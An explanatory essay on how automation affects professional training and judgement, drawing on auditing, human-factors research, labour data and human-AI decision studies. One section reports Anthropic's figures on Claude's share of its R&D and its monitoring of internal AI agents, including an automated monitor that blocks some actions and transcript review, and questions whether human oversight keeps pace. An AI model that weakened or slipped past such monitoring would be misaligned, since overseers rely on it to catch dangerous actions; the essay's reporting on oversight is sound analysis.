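The economist Gary Becker explained that firms hesitate to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere because a rival can hire the trained worker away. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano describes the usual solution, which is for beginners to do work that earns money while they learn. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If software reviews the contracts instead, the firm loses the income that paid for the associate's training.

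Suppose an audit firm could save $50,000 by giving a trainee's routine work to software. Doing that work would have made the trainee worth an extra $80,000 to whoever employed them later, but half the firm's trainees leave once they qualify. The firm can expect at most $40,000 from the training, so it chooses the software. Together, the trainee and all the firms are $30,000 worse off.

Unlike AccComp's managers, who didn't understand what their firm was losing, the managers in this example could understand the loss and still make the same choice, because most of it falls on other people. They might even plan to hire the experts they need from other firms, but the managers there have made the same plan.

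Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, modelled this arrangement as an apprenticeship. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, they assume that apprentices can't afford their training and can't simply promise to pay later. Apprentices work for the expert in exchange for training instead, and the expert has an incentive to prolong the training to get more labour from them.

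AI weakens this bargain by doing the simple work that apprentices used to do in exchange for training, but it may also strengthen it by making fully trained people more productive, which makes training more valuable. To compare these effects, Garicano and Rayo divide the value of what a trained person produces with AI by the value of what AI produces alone. If this ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72), apprenticeships are certain to remain at least as profitable as before.

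For example, if AI alone produces work worth $100 an hour and an expert with AI produces $300, the ratio is 3 and the apprenticeship is safe. If AI alone improves to $150 and the expert with AI stays at $300, the ratio falls to 2. The expert now has less knowledge worth paying for, so the training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI could end apprenticeships. A later version of *Training in the Age of AI* compares the expert with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, but the threshold is the same.

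The 2.72 figure depends on the model's assumptions, so firms shouldn't treat it as a target. The ratio is still useful for thinking about the problem, because training is at risk when AI improves faster at working alone than at helping experts. The 2024 trial with 50 doctors is not encouraging, since the language model scored higher alone than the doctors did with its help. But the trial used written cases, which leave out much of what doctors do for patients.

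*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes a loss that can happen even if firms hire as many beginners as before. In this model, novices learn tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down) by working alongside experts. The best methods spread because the most knowledgeable experts each teach several novices. Nobody can verify how much an expert has taught, so a contract can't guarantee that teaching.

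Automating entry-level work raises output immediately, but Ide shows that it can reduce growth and welfare in the long run if fewer people learn from the best experts. Suppose six juniors at an audit firm prepare schedules for the best partner's difficult bank audits. Software then takes over the schedules, and the firm moves the juniors to simpler clients under weaker partners. The number of junior jobs stays the same, but fewer juniors learn from the best partner. Conversely, technology that allowed the best partner to work with ten juniors would spread knowledge faster.

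### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence on junior jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do.

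They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in the data for July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

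Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or growing where they mainly use it to assist their work. Both findings fit the account in which firms save money by training fewer beginners.

However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

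In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think remote work is a better explanation. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with, such as software development and management consulting. A study that measures only exposure to AI could therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI. Firms have a reason to avoid hiring beginners into remote jobs, because beginners are harder to supervise and teach remotely. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues in which engineers who sat near their co-workers received 18.3 percent more feedback.

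Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, the junior share of new hires fell by around five percentage points more by 2025 in occupations with high exposure to either one than in those with low exposure. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They illustrate the remote-work effect by comparing financial analysts, who can often work from home, with construction carpenters, who can't. Relative to carpentry, about one in 20 new analyst hires had gone to a senior person instead of a junior one.

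The timing also supports them, at least for the start of the decline. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports that youth unemployment started to rise before AI spread.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work and that it kept widening until mid-2026. They add that remote work wouldn't explain why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks.

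Both teams may be partly right. One counted young employees up to June 2026, while the other measured the junior share of new hires only up to 2025. Remote work could have started the decline, and AI could have added to it later. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work made it easier for AI to do this, because firms had already separated junior office work into tasks that a machine could read. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI.

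A profession that hires fewer beginners will later have fewer experts whatever the cause, but the cause affects what firms can do about it. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic because managers can learn to supervise and teach people who work remotely. If AI is the main cause, firms would have to give up part of their savings.

Neither study looks at auditing in particular. Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, used data on 648 American audit offices from 2011 to 2019 to compare offices before and after they hired AI specialists. Offices that hired them later had 4.3 percent more auditor jobs than those that hadn't, with most of the increase among junior and mid-level staff. These offices' opinions on whether clients could stay in business also became more accurate. Law and Shen argue that an earlier finding by Fedyk and colleagues, that AI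 displaces auditors, is not robust.

This is evidence against any simple claim that AI reduces junior employment. But the data predate generative AI, which can do far more of a junior's work, and job counts don't measure how much juniors learned. In Ide's model, a firm can employ more juniors and teach them less.

### What a profession could gain

The Susskinds judge automation by what it does for the people who need professional help. In Sutton and colleagues' summary, the Susskinds argue that professional firms limit access to their services, while technology can turn expert work into routines that many more people and companies can afford. Someone with less training could lead the work with the help of an intelligent system. The Susskinds expect this to end in a "post-professional" society and think the disruption would harm only the professionals.

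TTD2 similarly predicts that a profession will lose more of its professional character as intelligent systems become more common in it. Sutton and colleagues are concerned about this because they want to know who would then produce new knowledge. But a profession's loss of special status is not by itself a loss to society, least of all to the people the profession never served.

The Susskinds are concerned with how many people can use what a profession knows now, while the eighth proposition is about how much the profession will know later. Automation could improve the first and harm the second. The harm would be more serious where knowledge goes out of date quickly. In a field that changes slowly, wider access to existing knowledge could be worth far more than slightly faster discovery. But tax rules change often, so somebody would have to keep working out what the new rules mean, or a tax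 program would eventually be wrong.

Sutton and colleagues also allow that intelligent systems could renew a field. By designing and using a new technique, a profession may learn something it would never have thought to look for. They see signs of this in auditing, where new AI techniques are changing how auditors work. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, expect a new kind of expert who directs AI systems, judges the results and takes responsibility for work that other people or machines produced. They warn that the same systems may remove the entry-level jobs in which people learn the judgement this requires.

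The board game Go is an encouraging example of renewal. Programs overtook the best human players in the 2010s. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to grade professionals' moves from before and after that point. The players made better moves after the programs overtook them, and tried more moves that nobody had played before. The eighth proposition would suggest the opposite, since players everywhere could study similar programs and might have ended up copying the same few openings.

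The study can also grade moves from every period by the same standard, because it uses a program that plays better than any human. No such standard exists for audit judgements, which makes stagnation in auditing hard to measure.

Go differs from auditing in ways that probably helped the players. They study with the programs but have to play their matches without them, so they never stop practising, and they find out whether they won. An auditor uses the system during the work and may never learn whether the reserve was large enough.

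## How much automation is too much

The theory of technology dominance predicts which way skill and judgement will change as people use a system more, but it sets no point at which a firm should stop automating. Its seventh proposition links longer use to a greater loss of ability. An auditor who lost a little ability over thirty years would fit that proposition as well as one who lost almost all of it in three. In their 2018 essay, Sutton and colleagues argued for systems that teach their users, but they gave no limit on automation and no method for finding one.

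Deciding how much automation is too much means weighing what a system adds in normal use against what happens when it is wrong or unavailable. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who study pilots and control-room operators, because they have measured both. They also have a way to compare how much different systems automate.

### Stages and levels

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They argued that the choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have a different level of automation. When the deciding stage has a low level of automation, the system offers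 the user several options. At a higher level it picks one and goes ahead unless the user objects, and at the highest it goes ahead without consulting the user.

The hotel group's credit file could pass through all four stages.

| Stage | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The system marks pages that mention guarantees | It collects the records and chooses which ones the auditor sees |
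| Analysing | It calculates the ratios the auditor asks for | It rates the borrower's financial condition |
| Deciding | It recommends a reserve of 30 percent | It sets the reserve at 30 percent unless the auditor objects |
| Acting | It drafts the accounting entry | It records the entry |

The degree of automation combines stage and level, so it rises when a system takes over a later stage of the work or does more within a stage. Recommending and deciding are different levels of the same stage. A firm can therefore raise the degree of automation without buying better software, just by changing the rule from "the auditor chooses" to "the auditor may object".

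CFILE, the 1985 program for bank auditors, left the auditor to gather all the information, did much of the analysis and recommended a reserve. A chatbot that reads the whole file can gather the information too, so it has a higher degree of automation even if it also stops at a recommendation.

This scale only ranks systems by how much they automate, and sometimes it can't rank one above another. For example, one program might rate the borrower without any help and leave the reserve to the auditor, while another does little analysis but proposes a reserve, and neither clearly automates more. There is also no unit of automation, so a claim that an audit is "60 percent automated" has no fixed meaning unless someone explains what they counted.

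### The lumberjack effect

More automation may improve routine work but leave people worse off when the system fails. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence for it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation). That evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

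Few of the studies reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the versions of the system within each study, once by degree of automation and once by how well people did with them. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means that the rankings match perfectly and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
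|---|---|---|
| Performance while the system worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as users rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

People with more automation tended to do better and feel less busy while the system worked, but they did worse when they had to take over. They also tended to have less situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on, such as an aircraft's altitude or what the autopilot is doing. The correlations show the direction and consistency of these effects but not their size, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third.

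The effects of automation changed when systems went from analysing information to deciding what to do. In the six studies that compared systems on either side of that line, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues thought that people who choose an action themselves keep better track of the situation and can take over more easily. They found no level below which automation had benefits without drawbacks, so they rejected the simple advice that a medium amount is best. Where people must be able to take over, they recommended keeping them partly involved in deciding and acting.

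That is the closest this research comes to a threshold, but it rests on very little data. Onnasch and colleagues looked for the boundary after they had the results, and only two of the six studies appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Fourteen of the 18 studies used students as participants.

The figures are also limited to failures in which the system stops and people have to do the task by hand, as AccComp's accountants did when their managers withdrew the asset software. The −0.34 excludes mistakes that arise when a system is still working, such as when it gives a junior a bad reserve. The meta-analysis counted those as signs of poor situation awareness.

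### A valve in a nuclear plant

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator. The operators ran a nuclear plant's pressure relief system with software that supported them through the test procedures. The software had one manual version and three increasingly automated ones. During the task, a valve failed to close.

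The crews handled the faulty valve about equally well whichever version of the automation they had. Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness, by their measure, improved with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack model's prediction. They concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts went beyond this one experiment. In an earlier exchange, they had questioned whether experimental data could predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. They shared the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so they preferred to draw design principles from studying complex work directly. If they are right, more experiments with students would not settle how much automation is too much for a control room.

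Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, because the valve had failed while the support software was still working. Software that helps operators manage faults should help them with a faulty valve, and more support might help them more. An equivalent test of whether audit software harms judgement would have auditors examine a failing hotel group using software that works perfectly.

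They had other objections. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failure. With only eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real difference. The test of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

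The objection about the valve is persuasive. The ratings are weaker evidence, because people can feel out of touch and still perform well. Wickens and colleagues were also defending their own model, and they admit that their meta-analysis had few studies of real operators in complex work and that its relevance to such settings is an open issue. The trade-off therefore has reasonable laboratory support, but the best-known attempt to test it on professionals was inconclusive.

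### From the control room to the office

Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2018 that many professionals were starting to look like pilots who sit back and watch the aircraft fly. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects needs to know the aircraft's height and speed at once. Losing track of a case for an hour should matter much less to an auditor, who has time to reread the file and ask a colleague, though even an extra day won't help one who no longer knows how to judge a hotel loan.

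Failures are also harder to see in an office than in a cockpit. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot knows that something has changed, but a reserve that is too low looks like any other number. AccComp's mistake went unnoticed for months, and an auditor who never hears of such mistakes may keep relying on a system that fails often.

The line between analysing and deciding is also less clear in an office. An operator who knows that the pressure is too high may still have to choose what to do about it, but analysing a loan can settle most of the decision. On an unsecured loan, CFILE's rating of the borrower could determine whether there was a reserve, so an auditor who accepted the rating had little left to decide.

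Automating the gathering of information can have the same effect. If a language model summarises the hotel group's forty pages and leaves out the letter from its largest customer, the auditor still chooses the reserve but can't take the letter into account. A firm that lets software do "only the analysis" therefore can't assume it is on the safe side of the boundary. The turning point may come earlier in knowledge work than it did in the experiments, but there is no comparable meta-analysis of knowledge work.

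### A worked illustration

A small model can illustrate how a firm might look for the right amount of automation. Its numbers are invented, so the result is not a finding.

An accountant does a share *u* of her cases unaided. The system does the rest, and she checks its answers. Her skill, *S*, runs from 0 to 1 and is also her chance of catching an error by the system. Each month, practice adds *gu*(1 − *S*) to her skill and forgetting removes *dS*, where *g* is how fast she learns and *d* how fast she forgets. Her skill settles where the two are equal:

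*S* = *gu* / (*gu* + *d*)

The system is wrong in a share *a* of cases and she is wrong in a share *h* of those she does herself. The total error rate is

*E* = (1 − *u*) × *a* × (1 − *S*) + *u* × *h*

The first part is the system's errors that the accountant misses, and the second is her own errors. Suppose *g* is 0.5, *d* is 0.05, and the system is wrong in 6 percent of cases and the accountant in 5 percent.

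| Cases she does unaided | Chance that she catches a system error | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 3.2% |
| 26% | 72% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 83% | 3.0% |
| All | No system to check | 5.0% |

The error rate is lowest when she does about 26 percent of the cases herself. Out of 1,000 cases, she does 260 and gets 13 wrong. The system does 740 and gets about 44 wrong, and she catches 32 of those. About 25 errors remain, compared with 60 if she never practises and 50 if the firm has no system.

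The first unaided cases are worth the most, because they take her from catching nothing to catching half of the system's errors. Later ones add less skill, but she still gets one in twenty of them wrong. The best share is

*u* = (√(*ad*(*g* + *d*) / *h*) − *d*) / *g*

As the system improves, this share falls. If the system is wrong in 2 percent of cases, the accountant should do about 11 percent of them unaided, which brings the total error rate down from 2 percent to 1.4. At a system error rate of 1 percent, she should do about 5 percent, and the gain is only about a tenth of a percentage point. Unaided work stops improving accuracy when *a* falls below

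*h* / (1 + *g*/*d*)

With these numbers, that error rate is about 0.45 percent, or one error in 220 cases. The system has to make one-eleventh as many errors as the accountant before her practice is no longer worthwhile. A manager who only compared their error rates would end her practice much earlier, as soon as the system made fewer mistakes than the accountant.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured *g* and *d* for audit judgement, so 26 percent is no guide for a real firm. The formula also leaves out several factors, some of which would raise the figure and others lower it.

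In this example, the accountant's own error rate stays at 5 percent however little she practises. In reality it would probably rise, which would make a small amount of unaided work less useful than it looks here. The example also has her learning nothing from checking. The customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson's study did seem to learn from the suggestions they read, and if the accountant learns from checking too, she needs fewer unaided cases.

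The model equates skill with catching errors, but a skilled person who has become complacent may not look for them. The model's accountant also never changes a right answer to a wrong one, though some of Goddard's doctors did.

The model treats every error as equally harmful and her time as free. If a missed system error did ten times as much damage as one of her own, the point at which practice stops being worthwhile would fall from 0.45 percent to 0.045 percent. If unaided cases took her all day, the firm might stop the practice well before either figure. The model also leaves out the value of being able to carry on when the system is unavailable.

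The formula gives the level where her skill eventually settles, which she could take years to reach. A trainee starts with almost no skill and needs more practice than the formula gives for someone whose skill has already settled. The formula also defines skill as what a person can do alone. Sutton and colleagues suggest that expertise should perhaps be judged by how well a person draws on outside facts and methods to make a decision. An accountant who uses a second tool to test the system's answer might catch errors that she couldn't find on her own.

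Some reasons for people to keep doing a task have nothing to do with accuracy. Hancock, a human-factors researcher, argued in 2014 that automating every technical function would eventually damage the quality of human life, and he discussed tasks and pastimes that people might want to exempt. He answered the question of how much is too much with "it depends", which puts the responsibility on whoever makes each design decision. His argument supports leaving people work they value more than it supports any particular way of dividing an audit between people and machines, because a client who pays for a reliable opinion could reasonably object to a less accurate one, even if the auditor enjoyed writing it.

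### How far Claude leads Anthropic's research

One AI company now publishes how much of its own knowledge work its systems do. It uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American jobs. Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks in AI research and development and rated each one from 0 to 5.

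| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up | Works as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
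| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, applied this scale to its own research and development. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, and it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

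The step from level 3 to level 4 closely resembles the one that mattered in the 2014 meta-analysis. The researcher makes the decisions at level 3, but supervises and approves Claude's work at level 4. About a quarter of Anthropic's measured work made this step within six months. If the laboratory results apply here, the people who supervise that work will find it harder to take over when Claude fails.

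Anthropic produced the 26 percent figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings. Epoch AI calls its scale "quite subjective". Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model that gave AI too much credit for shared work would inflate the figure. But the same bias in both months would not easily explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent, so the trend is probably more reliable than the level.

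The scale also leaves out how well people supervise. Raj reports monitoring figures that Anthropic published. About 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) work on the company's most-used internal platform at any time. An automated monitor checks their actions before they take them, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These figures cover monitoring for dangerous behaviour. They don't show how often a researcher finds a mistake in Claude's analysis of an experiment, which corresponds to *S* in the accountant's case.

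*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that include whether human oversight can keep up as AI speeds up AI research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own staff's.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separately reviewed Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.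 He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make the report harder to check. The faster pace is consistent with the rise in Claude's share of the work, but it isn't evidence that the people who approve that work could still do it themselves.

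## When human judgement adds nothing

A person who approves a system's work can become irrelevant because their involvement no longer makes the result more accurate, or because they no longer have any say over what the work is meant to achieve. Either can happen without the other. A bank's directors may be unable to assess any of its loans but still decide how much risk the bank takes. An auditor may correct one reserve in ten but have no influence over how cautious the firm's software is.

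### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), makes a similar distinction. It treats recent AI as an improvement in prediction, such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default, and uses "judgment" only for working out what each possible outcome would be worth. Professional judgement, as Arnold and Sutton understood it, includes both predicting outcomes and valuing them.

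Suppose a system puts the chance that the hotel group will default at 40 percent, and two auditors accept that figure. They have to decide whether to insist on a larger reserve. Let *F* be the cost of insisting on a reserve that turns out to be unnecessary, and *M* the cost of missing one that the bank needed. An auditor should insist when the chance of default is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

Two auditors agree about the hotels. One thinks a missed reserve is twice as bad as an unnecessary one, so her threshold is one-third and she insists on a reserve. Her colleague thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so his threshold is one-half and he doesn't. They can't settle how bad each mistake would be by learning more about the hotels.

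Thinking through what every outcome is worth takes effort. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, so improving one makes the other more valuable. In complex situations, with very many possible outcomes, the effect depends heavily on whether better prediction lets a firm automate the decision. If the auditors can agree on *F* and *M* in advance, the firm can put the threshold into the software, and nobody has to think about it when the next loan arrives.

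### When a weaker judge still helps

Researchers speak of complementarity when a person and a system together do better than either would alone. This can happen even when the person is less accurate than the system, because the person's mistakes and the system's may partly cancel out.

Suppose an auditor and a system each estimate the loss on a loan as a percentage of its value. Neither is biased, so neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let *H* be the spread (the standard deviation) of the auditor's errors and *A* the spread of the system's. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the firm gives the auditor's estimate a weight of *w* and the system's a weight of 1 − *w*, the square of the combined spread is

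*w*²*H*² + (1 − *w*)²*A*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rHA*

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

*w* = (*A*² − *rHA*) / (*H*² + *A*² − 2*rHA*)

Adding a human estimate to the system's helps only when *r*, the correlation between their errors, is below *A*/*H*, the spread of the system's errors divided by the spread of the human's. If the auditor's errors have a spread of 10 percentage points and the system's have a spread of 5, her estimate helps only if the correlation is below 0.5.

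| Correlation between errors (*r*) | Best weight for the auditor | Combined spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 4.97 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, her estimate should get about one-seventh of the weight. If the system's figure is 30 percent and hers is 44, the firm should use 32. At 0.5 it should use the system's figure alone. Above 0.5 the best weight for her estimate is negative, so in theory the firm could still use it by moving away from it, but it would have to know the correlation very precisely.

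The gain is small even when the auditor does help, and the firm can easily lose it by giving her estimate too much weight. At a correlation of 0.2, any weight above about 29 percent makes the combined estimate worse than the system's alone. A simple average, which gives her half the weight, has a spread of 6.0. An auditor who makes the final decision and treats the system as just another opinion will probably give herself far more than the optimal one-seventh.

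The condition also gets stricter as the system improves. If *A* falls from 5 to 2, the auditor adds something only if the correlation is below 0.2.

The auditor's errors are hard to keep independent of the system's because both work from the same file, and it becomes harder if she also learns her job from the system. Suppose that after several years of this the spread of her errors has fallen from 10 to 8, but the correlation has risen from 0.2 to 0.7. The limit is now 5/8, or 0.625, so combining her estimate with the system's no longer improves it. A firm that tested its auditors without the software would see that she had become more accurate, but not that her estimate had stopped adding anything to the system's.

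Seeing the system's answer first can reduce independence much faster. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. When the algorithm recommended leniency, lenient decisions in marginal cases rose by 30 to 40 percent. If such a recommendation is wrong, more judges will make the same mistake.

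The formula assumes that the firm gives the auditor the same weight on every loan. She could contribute much more if she knew which loans the system handles badly and left the rest alone. She might know, for example, that the system doesn't account for lost customers. But if she is wrong about its weaknesses, she will replace good answers with bad ones.

### People and AI in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations so that researchers can compare experiments with different scoring systems.

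People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.23. On average, then, there was no complementarity, and an organisation that cared only about the measured result should have used whichever was better alone.

The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments illustrates this difference by giving participants the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks.

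| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits what Arnold and Sutton predicted about expertise, and it would explain how the bird-watchers did so much better than the AI. The bird-watchers must have accepted many of its correct answers and rejected many of its wrong ones.

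The people judging hotel reviews also gained from the AI, improving from 55 to 69 percent. A manager who compared them only with their earlier performance would be pleased, even though they were making the AI's answers worse.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. They found much the same pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that the shortfall has grown since 2024.

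Fewer than one in ten of the newer results included the AI working alone, so the finding about complementarity is based on just those 171 results. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check, and warn that the agents may have missed or misread studies.

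The newer analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. This is only an association, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. But it makes sense given the earlier analysis, in which more than 95 percent of the systems had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The person then has to decide, case by case, whether to trust the AI, and this seems to be the step that people find difficult.

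When a person and a system together do worse than the better of the two would alone, removing the person isn't always the right response. The firm may not know in advance which is better, and the law may require a person to decide. The person may also still know something useful. Combining the two judgements with the right weights can't on average do worse than using the better one alone, so the losses must come from how people combine them.

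### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, worked out where the losses come from in radiology. They had 227 radiologists estimate the chance that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw an X-ray, and sometimes also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

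The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its score was 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked. Part of this information came from the clinical history, which the AI didn't receive and which made the radiologists' estimates significantly more accurate.

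Radiologists did no better on average when they were given the AI's estimates. Their own estimates moved 18 percent closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. They did better when the AI gave a very low probability that a patient had a condition, but worse when its estimate was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, about a quarter of what would be right if its evidence were entirely new to them. They also treated its evidence as new, as if *r* in the formula were zero, when much of it wasn't, since both had looked at the same X-ray.

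A radiologist can both underuse the AI and count its evidence twice. Suppose that 15 percent of patients like this one have a certain condition and the AI puts the chance at 30 percent. A radiologist who treats this as new evidence will raise her own estimate, because 30 is more than 15. But she may already have allowed for the shadow on the X-ray that led the AI to 30. If the shadow led her to a figure above 30, the AI's estimate is a reason to lower hers. Underusing the AI only makes it less helpful than it could be, but counting its evidence twice can move her estimate in the wrong direction, so more information can lead to a worse answer.

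Agarwal's team then calculated who should handle each case. If missing a condition costs less than about $100, almost every case should go to the AI, because a radiologist's time costs about $10 per patient. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. If radiologists correctly combined their own reading with the AI's estimate, far more cases should go to a radiologist who sees that estimate. The usual arrangement, in which the professional always sees the AI's answer and then decides, was rarely the best.

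This arrangement would also let radiologists practise without AI, although they would see few of the easy cases. The study is a limited guide to current systems. Its AI was an image classifier that processed only X-rays, and a newer system that could also process the clinical notes might remove much of the radiologists' advantage. Agarwal's team caution that generative AI may be different. The radiologists had seen fifty examples of the AI's output before they started, but had no long experience of working with it.

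### Judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real bail decisions in a large American city, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and it recommends release or detention, but the judge can overrule it.

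A strict judge will see fewer arrests among the people she releases simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova's team therefore compared each judge with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. The team couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so it could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges released.

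On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it, and nearly 70 percent did worse than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

These judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overruled the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. Angelova and colleagues think these judges made better use of information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more emphasis on defendants' mental health, drug use and money problems, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing about one defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release,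 they detained more people who posed little risk, with no detectable effect on the rate of misconduct.

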